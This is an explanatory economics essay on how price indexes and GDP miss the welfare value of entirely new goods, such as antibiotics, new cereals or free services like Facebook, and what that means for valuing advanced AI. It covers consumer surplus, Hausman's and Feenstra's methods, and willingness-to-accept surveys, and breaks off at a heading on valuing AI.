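# Accounting for entirely new goods when estimating the welfare value of advanced AI

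## What a new good does to welfare and to a price index

A new good is a product that nobody could buy at any price in an earlier period. Antibiotics are an example. According to the Rothschild Archive, the banker Nathan Mayer Rothschild died in 1836 of an infection that probably began as a boil. Reason Foundation's *Nothing to sneeze at* cites the historian David Landes, who thought Rothschild was probably the richest man in the world. He would likely have been cured by antibiotics, which did not exist yet. Today anyone who can reach a doctor or a pharmacy can get them cheaply.

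Rothschild's case is extreme, but milder versions are common. In *Cornucopia*, DeLong (2000) judged that most Americans now have material comforts and capabilities that even the richest people of earlier centuries could not have. Real income statistics measure such gains poorly because they compare the prices of the same goods at different dates, and antibiotics had no price in 1836.

Advanced AI may bring more goods of this kind, such as a treatment for a disease that no doctor can treat now, or something nobody has thought of yet. How much of AI's value would lie in such goods, and would the usual measures of living standards count it? In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that they would. The paper argues that general-purpose robots could make people enormously better off without an explosion in measured output,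 or could cause such an explosion without making people enormously better off. Judging that claim requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### Surplus and the cost of living

Economists use a number called utility to describe how well off a person is. It is higher for combinations of goods that the person prefers. They usually assume diminishing marginal utility, which means that each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. On a cold night, for example, a first blanket helps much more than a fifth. So people buy more of a good only as its price falls, and the demand curve shows how much they buy at each price.

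Take a buyer with an income of $1,000 a year and a product for which her yearly demand is

q = (50 − p) / 10

where p is the price in dollars and q the number of units. At $30 she buys two units, at $40 one, and at $50 none. Fifty dollars is the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy any of the good. (Some economists call it the virtual price or the choke price.) Before the product exists, she is in the same position as if shops sold it for $50: she has none of it and spends all her money on other things.

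Now the product comes on the market at $20. She buys three units for $60, though she would have paid more than that for them. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for a good minus what they did pay. On a graph it is the triangle between the demand curve and the price, and here its area is ½ × 3 × ($50 − $20) = $45. Her income is the same as before, and so are all other prices, so the $45 is her whole gain from the product's arrival. (The sum is exact because her demand for this product does not depend on her income. Otherwise it would be an approximation.)

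A cost-of-living index expresses the same gain as a fall in the spending a person needs to be equally well off. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, give the standard definition, which is the minimum spending needed to reach a given level of well-being in one period divided by the minimum needed to reach the same level in another. Before the product arrived, the buyer needed $1,000 to reach her level of well-being. Afterwards she needs only $955 to reach the same level, so a true cost-of-living index falls from 100 to 95.5.

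Over a century the gap between such an index and the official one could be large. Bresnahan and Gordon illustrate this by asking whether you would rather spend $1,000 from the 1893 Sears, Roebuck mail-order catalogue or from the 1993 one. Official figures put prices more than ten times higher in 1993, which is a strong reason to choose 1893. Yet Bresnahan and Gordon suppose that most people would want to use both, spending the first few hundred dollars at 1893 prices, on things like work pants at $2.29 a pair, and the last few hundred on video recorders and compact-disc players. They think most people, if asked how many times more money a given standard of living now takes, would say three, five or seven. This is a guess, since the two economists ran no survey, but it explains why they thought the official index rose too fast.

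### How a good enters the index

Statistical offices cannot compute the true index directly. Most use a Laspeyres-type index, which means that every month they reprice a basket of goods whose quantities come from an earlier period. According to the IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, the results lie in practice somewhere between the cost of a fixed basket and the cost of living. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the US consumer price index, explicitly aims to measure the cost of living, as Matsumoto and Stockburger (2025), both of the BLS, explain in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes*.

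Baskets go out of date, so statistical offices revise them. Britain's Office for National Statistics does this every year (ONS 2026). For 2026 it added 27 items, including houmous, alcohol-free beer and dashboard cameras, and removed 19, which left 760. In January it collected prices for both the old items and the new ones. It uses the old basket to measure the price change from December to January and the new basket for changes after January, then chains the two into one series.

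No one compares the January price of a dashboard camera with an earlier price, so the camera's arrival cannot move the index, however much the camera is worth to drivers. US practice has the same effect. *New Goods and New Outlets* (2002), part of a National Research Council panel's report on the US index, describes a link that leaves the index's level unchanged when a good is added.

In the example, the index stays at 100 when the office links the product in at $20. Measured real income is $1,000 divided by this unchanged price level, so it doesn't change either, and neither measure includes the $45. This is new-goods bias, the error in a price index, and so in measured real income, from ignoring the gain when a good first becomes available.

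Later the price falls to $10. The buyer now takes four units and her surplus is ½ × 4 × ($50 − $10) = $80, which is $35 more than before. This time the office has two prices to compare, and how much of the gain it counts depends on the quantities it uses. If it uses the old quantity, it multiplies three units by the $10 saving and gets $30. If it averages the old and new quantities, it gets 3.5 × $10 = $35, the full gain. Current quantities are slow to collect, so the headline US index relies on spending data from two years earlier, and a version with up-to-date weights isn't final until about a year later.

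| Stage | Price | Units a year | Spending | Consumer surplus | Gain at this stage | Gain the index records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | none (reservation price $50) | 0 | $0 | $0 | – | – |
| Entry | $20 | 3 | $60 | $45 | $45 | $0 |
| Later price fall | $10 | 4 | $40 | $80 | $35 | $30 to $35 |

The two gains are of the same kind, and in principle the same arithmetic works for both. In 1940 John Hicks showed how to treat a good's arrival as a price fall from its reservation price. Here the price falls from $50 to $20 and the quantity rises from zero to three units, so the gain is the average quantity, 1.5, times the $30 fall, or $45. The averaging is essential because a pure Laspeyres index uses only old quantities, which include none of the new good. It would multiply the price fall by zero and leave out the gain even if the office knew the reservation price exactly.

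Nobody buys a good at its reservation price, so economists have to infer that price from sales at lower prices. The National Research Council panel judged the methods too uncertain for an official statistic and advised the BLS not to try to estimate reservation prices.

Several members of the panel would have objected even to a perfect estimate, because they thought it a perversion of language to call the arrival of the cell phone or the birth control pill a fall in the price level. I think they have a point about the word "price" in an index that central banks use to steer inflation. But people also divide incomes by that index to measure the standard of living, and that measure should include the $45. The same panel members conceded that the national accounts have no other place for it.

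### When the office is late

The longer a statistical agency takes to add a new good to the basket, the more of the good's gains the statistics omit. Video recorders went on sale in the United States in the 1970s. The National Research Council panel recounts that Americans bought about 400,000 of them in 1978, at an average price of more than $1,200. The BLS added them to the index in 1987, when sales had reached almost 12 million a year and the average price was under $500. The index therefore left out both the gain at entry and a 60 percent fall in price. If the office in the example had waited until the price was $10, it would have recorded none of the $80.

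When new products get cheaper fast, adding them to a price index a few years late makes the index fall much more slowly. The panel cites the economist Ellen Dulberger's calculations for computer chips. Her index fell by 29.2 percent a year when new chips were added one year after launch, by 20.1 percent a year when they were added after three years, and hardly at all when they were added after five.

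Statistical offices have since become quicker to update their price indexes. The BLS now replaces its whole sample of most items over four years, and since 2023 it has updated its spending weights annually. According to Matsumoto and Stockburger, this brings in new varieties of existing products, such as electric bicycles, though with a lag. Products that fit no existing category, such as smartwatches, are harder to place.

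Adding a product to the index late can also bias the index downward. Some firms launch a product at a low price to win customers and raise the price afterwards, so a statistical office that adds the product late misses the increase. Reinsdorf, Liegey and Stewart describe a related downward bias in clothing and cars, where manufacturers tend to raise prices when they introduce new styles and models. Products also disappear, and the people who liked them lose a surplus that no index measures. The gain from a new product's arrival is less ambiguous, because buyers who have no use for it can keep buying the old goods as long as those stay on sale at the same prices.

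A cost-of-delay estimate measures the welfare lost when a technology arrives later than it could have. If the product in the example comes a year late, the buyer loses $45, but an estimate based on measured real income would put her loss at zero. It would do the same for any new good held back by a delay to advanced AI.

### What real GDP adds up

Real GDP is a country's output after an adjustment for price changes, and it has the same blind spot. Trammell starts from consumption, whose real growth is an average of the growth of each good, with the good's share of spending as its weight:

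g = Σ σᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. If a good takes 20 percent of spending and its quantity grows by 1 percent, it adds 0.2 percent to the total. A good that goes from zero units to three has an infinite growth rate and an initial spending share of zero. The formula has no sensible value for that step, so in practice the statistics count the good's growth only from the next step onward.

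This average tracks welfare if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people split their budget among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. Growth in real consumption then equals growth in a suitable index of utility, regardless of which good grows first. Trammell notes that the new-goods problem would then be only a gap in the data, and that asking people what they would pay for their first units of a new good and adding the answer would correct the measure.

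The buyer in the example does not have homothetic preferences. At $20 she buys three units whether her income is $1,000 or $2,000, so the product's share of her budget falls from 6 percent to 3 percent. Real people's preferences aren't homothetic either. The rich, for example, spend a smaller share of their money on basic food than the poor do. Non-homothetic preferences create a deeper problem for new goods than the missing $45.

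### A better good, a free good and a good without precedent

Products called "new" raise quite different problems for a price index. Many are better versions of old products. The electronic calculator, for example, did what slide rules and mechanical calculators had already done, which Bresnahan and Gordon call repackaging. The simplest example, from Trammell's talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, is a loaf of bread twice as big as the old loaves, since people could already get the same amount of bread by buying two.

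Statistical offices have tools for new versions of existing products. For a bigger package, they compare prices per unit of weight. For televisions or phone service, the BLS uses hedonic adjustment, which regresses price on features and removes the part of a price difference that the features explain. These methods capture nearly all the value of a new version if some amount of the old one would do just as well. There is also less value to miss when a close substitute already exists. Suppose that in the example an older product already did the same job equally well for $21. Nobody would pay more than $21 for the new product, so its arrival at $20 would be worth about $3 to the buyer instead of $45.

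Free goods, such as fine weather, need not be new. The US index leaves out goods that are always free, for practical reasons. If the product in the example were free, the buyer would use five units and enjoy a surplus of $125, but its weight in the index would be zero because she would spend nothing on it. The index would also leave out later improvements to the product, whereas a good with a price counts normally once it is in the basket.

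Brynjolfsson (2025), in *GDP-B*, a presentation on a proposed supplement to GDP, gives photography as an example. People took about 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from 50 cents to zero. Free goods can lower GDP. When readers moved from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to Wikipedia, GDP lost the encyclopaedia's sales and did not count the use of Wikipedia. Readers were still better off, but part of their gain was money that the old publisher no longer received, so society gained less than readers did.

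The first antibiotic differs from both the calculator and Wikipedia. It had a price, and Bresnahan and Gordon treat it as fundamentally new because no earlier drug could kill bacteria in the same way. No close substitute limited what a dying patient would pay, so its reservation price was far above its market price. Rothschild might have paid most of his fortune for it. For a good like this, the welfare gain at entry can be much larger than the gains from all later price falls, and linking omits the gain at entry.

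How many goods are like this depends partly on how one describes them. One can treat the car as something without precedent, or as a cheaper way to get fast and flexible transport, which people had always wanted and which horses and railways supplied badly. Bresnahan and Gordon say that one can argue either side for most great inventions. Treating a new good as a cheaper way to meet an old want is useful because it gives economists an old cost to compare with the new one. This works less well for the antibiotic, because in 1836 no amount of spending on doctors could reliably buy what the drug does.

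A new good can sell well without making people better off. Bresnahan and Gordon give the example of hemlines. When long skirts come into fashion, buyers no longer accept short ones as a substitute, so the triangle method would show a surplus from long skirts. When fashion reverses a few years later, it would show another surplus from short skirts. Buyers wanted novelty each time, and an accurate estimate would subtract the value that the old skirts lost when they went out of style.

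Even for the car, the surplus is hard to estimate because it depends on what else exists. A car is worth little without fuel and roads, and it became worth much more once people had built suburbs and supermarkets around it. Residents of a suburb today would be very badly off without cars, but their grandparents managed without them in neighborhoods where they could walk to the shops and knew the people they met. Bresnahan and Gordon conclude that valuing the car by what today's suburban residents would lose without it surely overstates what it was worth as a new good.

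## Inferring a new good's value from market data

Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, trace the usual way of valuing new goods to Hicks's 1940 article, which applied the same reasoning to rationing. If a government limits each household to two eggs a week, the shop price no longer shows what an egg is worth. Hicks replaced it in the price index with the higher price at which households would have chosen to buy two eggs. A good that does not exist yet is like a good with a ration of zero, so the index should use its reservation price, the price at which households would choose to buy none. Economists estimate this from purchases at lower prices.

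Purchases are better evidence of value than most because buyers spend their own money. People who buy a new cereal could have kept buying the old ones, so they presumably expect to like it better. Price changes then show how strong the preference is. If most buyers drop the product after a small price rise, something else must serve them nearly as well, whereas if most keep buying it, they would lose more by going without. With data on enough price changes, an economist can estimate the demand curve and the surplus under it without knowing why anyone likes the product.

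### Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios

The best-known application is Hausman's (1996) *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, which studies Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal General Mills launched in 1989. Hausman chose it because it looked like a hard case. The company already sold Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios, so a third variety might have added almost nothing. American cereal makers launched about 190 brands between 1980 and 1992, in a market that began with about 160. They later withdrew more than 95 of the new brands, and only two reached 1 percent of sales by weight. Yet brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of the cereal people ate.

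Hausman used till records from supermarkets in seven metropolitan areas. They gave each brand's weekly sales and average price per pound for 137 weeks, from January 1990 to August 1992. He modelled the shopper's decision in three stages: how much to spend on cereal, how to split that among adult, children's and family cereals, and which brand to buy within each group. For the nine family cereals, the last stage has the form

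wᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ log(y / P) + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ log pⱼ

where wᵢ is brand i's share of spending on family cereals, y is total spending on them, P is a price index for the group and pⱼ is the price of brand j. Each γᵢⱼ measures how brand i's share responds to brand j's price. Since every pair of brands has its own γ, the data can show that Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios competes more closely with Honey-Nut Cheerios than with Corn Flakes. To find the reservation price, Hausman raised the new cereal's own price in the equation until its share reached zero.

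Estimating the γs is difficult because shops may raise a cereal's price when it becomes popular. High prices then coincide with high sales, and buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Hausman used prices in other cities to isolate price changes that came from costs. Manufacturers ship cereal nationally, so more expensive ingredients or packaging raise prices in both Boston and Chicago. If surges in demand are local, as he assumed, the part of Boston's price that moves with Chicago's must reflect costs. Economists call a variable used this way, such as Chicago's price, an instrument.

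He estimated that a 1 percent price rise would cut sales of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios by about 2.2 percent. He put the reservation price at $7.14 a pound, about twice the average price of $3.48. This estimate is rough, and its 95 percent confidence interval reaches down to $4.75. The surplus estimate, $32,268 per city per week with a standard error of $3,384, is more precise because few people would buy the cereal at close to $7, so the uncertain top of the demand curve adds little surplus. Nationally, the surplus was $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents a person.

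Hausman then estimated how much such launches distort the price index for cereal. New brands had about 25 percent of the market after ten years. He reasoned that if each had a reservation price of twice its actual price, the index would be about 25 percent too high by the end of the decade. That looks too large even on his own evidence. He multiplied the new brands' share by the whole gap between the reservation price and the actual price, as though every buyer would have paid the full $7. Most would not have, so his method overstates the surplus. The sales figures in his paper imply that people spent about $71,000 per city per week on Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, so the surplus was about 45 percent of spending on the brand. If the same percentage held for all the new brands, the error would be about 11 percent over the decade, or roughly 1 percent a year.

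### Doubts about the demand curve

Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment printed with Hausman's paper, agreed that a large surplus from such a minor variety would be an important finding. The magazine *Brandweek* had counted more than 22,000 new products in 1994, most of them presumably no more original than this one. Bresnahan accepted that the demand system was flexible enough that it had not produced the result by itself; his main doubt was about the instrument.

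Bresnahan showed algebraically that when an economist uses a good's price in one city as an instrument for its price in another, national shifts in demand bias the estimate toward a steep demand curve, and so toward a large surplus. Suppose General Mills advertises Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios nationally. Demand rises in every city, and shops everywhere charge a little more. An economist who uses Chicago's price as an instrument for Boston's will mistake the increase for a rise in costs. Boston's shoppers will seem to have kept buying despite it, and the economist will conclude that they had no good substitute. Fads and the slow acceptance of a new brand would have the same effect. Hausman had argued, as a partial defence, that supermarkets don't adjust their prices to demand in a given week. Bresnahan answered that this helps only if shops cannot foresee the shift, and he thought it unwise to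 assume that retailers hear nothing about a campaign in advance.

Nobody can tell from these data how large the bias was. Hausman pointed out that the same technique gave much higher elasticities for brands of beer, between about 4 and 6, so its estimates do not always imply strong brand loyalty. But brewers also advertise nationally, so the true elasticities for beer may be higher still. Borusyak, Caceres Bravo and Hull (2025), in *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments*, propose a method for constructing instruments that relies on supply shocks unrelated to demand and puts no restrictions on which products firms choose to launch.

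Hausman himself pointed out that prices in his data varied by around 50 percent but never came near $7.14, so the top of the demand curve is an extrapolation. To get a more conservative estimate, he drew a straight line that touches the curve at the average price and has the same slope there. As long as the true curve bows inward, the line meets the price axis below the true reservation price, and the triangle under it gives a lower bound on the surplus. For Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, the line reached zero sales at between $5.55 and $5.94, about 65 percent above the actual price. This method guards against overestimating the surplus through extrapolation, but not against an error in the slope at the average price, which Bresnahan suspected.

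Hausman and Bresnahan also disagreed about the prices of other cereals. After launching a new brand, a company can charge more for its old ones, because some customers who leave over the higher prices will switch to the new brand. Hausman calculated that General Mills would raise the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios by about 8 cents a pound and Cheerios by 1 cent, which would reduce consumers' gain by about 15 percent. His calculation held the prices of Kellogg and other rivals fixed. Bresnahan expected rivals to cut their prices in response, and thought this effect was generally more important. If Bresnahan was right, shoppers gained more from the launch than the new brand's demand curve alone implies.

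### What launch costs imply

Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, answered the sceptics with an argument that doesn't need instrumental variables. Advertising and promotion for a new cereal cost $20 million to $40 million in the first year, which the company could not recover if the brand failed. A firm will spend that much only if it expects to sell the product well above the cost of making it, which it can't do if a small price rise would send its customers elsewhere. Firms keep paying for launches, which suggests that successful new products have fairly steep demand curves and so produce a surplus for buyers as well as a profit for the seller.

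In the simple case where the demand curve is a straight line and each unit costs the same to make, a profit-maximizing firm's profit before launch costs is exactly twice its customers' surplus. So if launches at least break even on average, buyers gain at least half of what the launches cost.

In a footnote, Hausman considers a case in which this fails. If the $20 product from the earlier example costs $10 to make, and an equally good older product again sells for $21, the seller makes a $30 profit on the three units while the buyer gains only about $3. Hausman thinks such cases are unlikely for most new products because brand names matter to people. He also concedes that part of a new product's profit comes at the expense of rival firms, so society may gain less than the buyers and the seller combined.

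His estimates are far larger for products with fewer close substitutes than a cereal has. He put American consumers' gain from the mobile phone at more than $50 billion in 1994 and $111 billion in 1999. He also cites Amil Petrin's 2002 study of the minivan, which found large benefits for consumers using a different technique, a discrete-choice model, in which each household picks one vehicle from those on sale. The economist describes each vehicle by features such as size and weight, and uses those features to estimate demand for a new vehicle.

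Describing goods by their attributes works better for cars than for food. Hausman could not see how to describe Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios this way, beyond perhaps the amount of apple and cinnamon, and when he had tried to explain choices among French champagnes, he could never find an effect of the bubbles. The simplest discrete-choice model, the logit, also tends to overvalue new goods. It assumes that a new product takes customers from all existing products in proportion to their sales, so a minivan would draw as many buyers from a popular sports car as from an equally popular station wagon. In reality, most would come from the station wagon, and they would gain less from the switch.

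### A shortcut that needs two numbers

A demand system like Hausman's takes a lot of data and skilled work, so few statistical offices could build one for every category of supermarket goods. In 1994 Robert Feenstra published a much simpler method. It needs only the share of spending on new goods and the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change.

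In exchange, the method assumes that s is the same for every pair of goods. Economists call such preferences CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. Under them, the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of well-being is

e = (Σ bᵢ pᵢ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

where pᵢ is the price of good i and bᵢ reflects how much people like it. Each good's share of spending equals its own term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Now let a new good arrive while all other prices stay the same. Call the sum over the old goods A and the new good's term B. The old goods' share of spending is now λ = A / (A + B), and the new cost divided by the old cost is

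((A + B) / A)^(1/(1−s)) = λ^(1/(s−1))

The b terms no longer appear. We don't need to measure how much people like the new good, because the share of their money they spend on it at its current price already reflects that.

Suppose new goods take 5 percent of spending, so that λ = 0.95. With s = 3, the exponent is ½, and the cost of living falls by 2.5 percent, to √0.95 ≈ 0.975 of its old level. With s = 6, when the new goods have closer substitutes, the drop is only 1.0 percent. With s = 1.5, it is 9.8 percent.

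If the old goods' prices change too, the statistician computes an ordinary price index for those goods and multiplies it by this factor. Goods that disappear raise the cost of living. If products that have since vanished used to take 2 percent of spending, the factor becomes (0.95 / 0.98)^(1/(s−1)), and at s = 3 the cost of living falls by 1.5 percent instead of 2.5.

As s falls toward 1, the implied fall in the cost of living approaches 100 percent. At s = 1.1, the same 5 percent of spending implies a 40 percent fall. At s = 1 the exponent requires a division by zero, and at s = 0.5 the formula gives 1.11, which would mean that the new good raised the cost of living by 11 percent even though people were free not to buy it. The formula fails when s is 1 or less because the assumed preferences then give a person zero utility if she has none of some good, however much she has of everything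 else. Before the good arrived, no amount of money could have given her the standard of living she has now, so there is no finite earlier cost to compare with today's. The formula therefore applies only to goods that people could have managed without, and it is most reliable for goods they would hardly have missed.

### How much the shape of the curve matters

Suppose that an economist knows a new good's share of spending and the elasticity of demand at its current price, and nothing else. If the demand curve is a straight line, the gain as a fraction of total spending is

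share / (2 × elasticity)

which is about 0.8 percent for a share of 5 percent and an elasticity of 3. This is the lower bound that Hausman recommends. On a curve with constant elasticity the gain is roughly share / (elasticity − 1), close to Feenstra's result. The table compares the straight line with Feenstra's formula for new goods that take 5 percent of spending.

| Elasticity | Gain with a straight-line demand curve | Fall in the cost of living with CES preferences |
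|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.3% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Diewert and Feenstra show that the estimated gain from a new good is always more than twice as large with a constant-elasticity (CES) demand curve as with a straight-line one. Both curves pass through the current price with the same slope, so they differ mainly at prices that few or no buyers have ever faced. As the price rises, the straight line soon reaches a reservation price, where demand is zero, while the CES curve implies that somebody still buys a little at any price.

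At $20, the buyer in the earlier example spends $60 on the product and her elasticity of demand is two thirds. The straight-line formula gives her a surplus of $60 / (2 × ⅔) = $45, which is right. A constant-elasticity curve with the same slope at $20 gives her an infinite surplus, and her actual curve could not be identified from a few small price changes around $20. Hausman observes that a firm able to set its own price would not stop at a point like this, since it could take in more money by raising the price and selling less. The problem is therefore rare for new branded goods. An old antibiotic might be an exception, because many firms compete to sell it cheaply and patients would still buy it at a much higher price.

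Diewert and Feenstra tested how much functional form matters, using sales of 19 varieties of frozen orange juice at one supermarket near Chicago. The data cover 39 four-week periods between 1989 and 1994. Two varieties arrived in the ninth period, and another disappeared and came back twice. Assuming CES preferences, they estimated s at 6.62 and found that the two new varieties lowered the cost of juice by 0.8 percent. They then fitted a quadratic utility function, which lets some pairs of varieties be closer substitutes than others and gives finite reservation prices. The estimated gain from new varieties was then about a sixth of the CES figure.

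The shape of the demand curve alone should account for a factor of two or a little more. The rest of the difference came from the elasticity. Demand for the new varieties was about three times as elastic in the quadratic model as in the CES model, which used a single elasticity for all varieties. Hausman had found something similar with cereal. The CES model, which treated Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios as no closer to Honey-Nut Cheerios than to Shredded Wheat, put the surplus at about three times his main estimate.

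The smaller figure for juice is not necessarily correct. The quadratic model had 111 parameters to estimate from 680 observations. It explained less than 40 percent of the variation in price for five of the 19 varieties, including the one that kept disappearing. Diewert and Feenstra think that statistical agencies could realistically use the CES method, but that most would struggle with the more flexible quadratic one.

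A single elasticity can also make the estimate too low. Suppose an antibiotic accounts for 0.1 percent of all spending and a statistician applies s = 3, an elasticity estimated from ordinary goods. The formula then lowers the cost of living by 0.05 percent. Yet for someone in Nathan Rothschild's position, rich and dying of an infection, the drug would have been worth most of a fortune. The formula misses this value because the drug is cheap, which keeps its share of spending small, and because an elasticity that fits orange juice or headache pills does not reflect how few substitutes a patient with a fatal infection has.

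### Thousands of products at once

Because the method is so simple, economists could apply it to whole shopping baskets instead of single products. Christian Broda and David Weinstein found that cumulative US inflation from 1994 to 2003 was about seven percentage points lower than the official index showed. This means people would have paid about 7 percent of their income to choose from the goods of 2003 instead of those of 1994. Innovations in electronics, drugs, prepared foods and household appliances mattered most. The bias was larger in expansions than in recessions, so official statistics also made the business cycle look milder than it was.

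Redding and Weinstein extended the approach to changes in taste. If shoppers come to like one brand more and another less, they can gain by shifting their spending toward the first, even when no price has changed. Redding and Weinstein argue that price indexes that ignore such shifts substantially overstate the rise in the cost of living.

Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, compared several of these indexes on the same retail data. Their sample included headphones, coffee makers, memory cards, work shoes and boys' jeans from 2014 to 2018, and a decade of food sales. Redding and Weinstein's index rose 3.2 to 12.4 percentage points a year more slowly than a traditional one, depending on the product. The calculation already leaves out recently launched items when measuring changes in taste. With a looser definition of a continuing product, the index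 often gave implausibly low inflation. Feenstra's original index does not require this choice, and Ehrlich and colleagues still consider it a useful benchmark.

Changes in how many shops stock a product may explain some of the problem. A typical new memory card triples its market share in its first year and then loses share, partly because the number of shops that stock it rises and falls. A formula that infers taste from market share will count wider distribution as a growing taste for the product.

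A more basic problem is that these data count any item with a new barcode as a new product, even if only the packaging has changed. Feenstra's formula treats a resized box of cereal with a new code as a new good, and its share of spending as evidence of its value. In the five non-food groups, between 4.5 and 13.5 percent of items entered or left the market every quarter, so false novelties could add up. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer the hedonic approach, which compares products by their features. Their hedonic index ran between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points a year below the traditional one, and small changes in method affected it much less. But this approach can only help value a product that shares features with something already on sale.

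### What investors expect

All these estimates need sales data, which many industries do not publish in a usable form. *New Products*, by Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, uses share prices instead. When a company announces a product, its share price should rise by the present value of the profits investors expect from that product, whether it is a household appliance or a new version of ChatGPT.

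The researchers collected product announcements by listed US companies from 2002 to 2021, using two commercial databases and a neural network that identified genuine launches among hundreds of thousands of news articles. They dropped announcements that fell within a day of earnings reports, mergers or other big news. For the rest, they measured how far each share price rose beyond what general market movements would predict. This excess rise averaged about 0.29 percent on the day of the announcement, and about 0.13 percent remained after nine trading days.

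To value products, the researchers used only the announcements after which the company's share price rose. This keeps rises that happened by chance but drops chance falls, which will inflate the total unless the researchers adjust for it. Leaks lower the total, because investors who already know about a product have no reason to react when the company announces it.

The last step uses a model of competition among all listed firms to estimate what rivals lose and consumers gain. The October 2025 version of *New Products* estimates the total gain at 0.2 to 0.4 percent of US GDP a year, up from 0.15 to 0.20 percent in an earlier draft. In that draft, the top tenth of new products consistently produced more than 85 percent of the gains. An average over ordinary launches is therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough's value.

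About 60 percent of the gain goes to producers. Mukherjee and colleagues say this is because most new products come from firms with a lot of market power. But share prices reflect only profits, so the estimate of consumers' gain depends on the demand model. By Hausman's arithmetic, a firm that earns $100 from a new product with an elasticity of 3 leaves its customers a surplus of $50 if the demand curve is a straight line and $150 if elasticity is constant.

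Consumers' 40 percent share comes to about 0.1 percent of GDP a year. Broda and Weinstein's estimate of 7 percent over nine years is nearly 0.8 percent of income a year, all of it for consumers. The studies cover different goods and years, which explains some of the gap, and their demand models probably explain more. The stock-market estimate also leaves out products, such as Wikipedia, whose makers have no listed shares.

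## Asking people what they would accept to give a good up

Wikipedia has no price and no shareholders, so supermarket data and share prices can't show what it is worth, but its readers may know. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018) explored asking large numbers of people online whether they would go without a free service in return for money. A person's willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which she would give up something she has.

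For a good that a person already buys, WTA measures consumer surplus. The buyer in the earlier example, who buys three units at $20 each, would need $45 to go without them, because she would lose units worth $105 to her but save $60. Experimenters can also offer any amount, from $5 to $500, whereas Hausman had to extrapolate to prices that no cereal buyer had faced.

### Adding free goods to GDP

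Brynjolfsson and four co-authors, among them Diewert, use such answers to extend GDP. They call the result GDP-B, with B for benefits. Let c(u, p, z) be the least that a household must spend on market goods, at prices p, to reach a level of well-being u when it also has an amount z of a free good. Without the free good it would have to buy more of other things to be equally well off, and the extra spending is its WTA:

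m = c(u, p, 0) − c(u, p, z)

The amount people would accept to give up a free good can be large even when one more unit of it is worth nothing to them. People stop looking at an online map once another look would not help them, but they would still want compensation for losing online maps altogether.

Adding up m over all users and including it in GDP gives what the researchers call total income, T. Growth between two periods is then

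GDP-B growth = (T₁ / T₀) / P

where P is the rise in the official price level. A free good that did not exist in the first period adds nothing to T₀, so nobody has to estimate the reservation price it would have had then. A statistical office could therefore leave its published GDP figures alone and run a survey alongside them.

The researchers tried this in 2016 and 2017 with 2,885 American Facebook users. Each chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment, which was set at random to one of 12 amounts between $1 and $1,000. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out one in every 200 choices and could check remotely whether someone had logged in. Economists call such a design incentive-compatible, because honest answers serve the participants best. Someone who misstates how much she values Facebook may miss a payment she would have preferred,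 or give up Facebook for too little.

Half of people would give up Facebook for $42.17 a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $32.53 to $54.47. That is $506 a year per user, or $102 billion for 202 million users, in a year when GDP was $19.39 trillion. Including this value raises growth between 2003, the year before Facebook's launch, and 2017 by 0.68 percentage points in total, or 0.05 points a year.

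A second version of GDP-B does use a reservation price. The researchers drew a straight line through the survey answers and extended it to the payment at which nobody would keep Facebook, about $2,790 a year in 2017 dollars. They then treated the $506 as Facebook's price. The triangle between the two figures is worth $1,143 per user, or $231 billion in total, and adds 0.11 points to annual growth. But they left out the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers when they drew the line. Including those answers raises the total to $1,013 billion, because more than a fifth of the people offered $1,000 refused it. The triangle is also hard to interpret, since $506 is already the full amount the median user would lose without Facebook. The total-income version is simpler and depends much less on a few extreme answers.

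GDP already includes Facebook's advertising revenue, but that revenue is a poor measure of users' benefit, because advertisers pay for views regardless of what viewers get out of the page. GDP-B therefore does not count Facebook twice when it adds that benefit. A user who dislikes the advertisements or worries about her data will ask for less money to leave, so her WTA already accounts for those drawbacks.

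The method can also value part of a product. Late in 2017, 213 students at a Dutch university each named the smallest sum for which they would give up their phone's cameras for a month. The researchers picked one student in 50 and compared that student's sum with a random price. If the price was higher, the student received that amount, and the researchers sealed the cameras with signed tape that broke if anyone peeled it off. A curve fitted to the answers gave a median of €68.13 a month, with a confidence interval from about €34 to €137. Analysts thought such cameras cost $20 to $35 to make.

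If all Dutch smartphone users valued their cameras this highly, growth from 2008 to 2017 would have been 0.21 percentage points a year higher, according to a 2023 version of the paper. Its abstract gives 0.63 points, but the stated assumptions do not support that figure. Even the lower figure may be too high. For 59 percent of the students, the phone was their only camera, so they could not take photographs during the month its lenses were sealed. Before smartphones, more of them would have owned a separate camera. Bresnahan and Gordon's warning about valuing the car by what people would lose today applies here too.

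### What Americans would accept to go without AI

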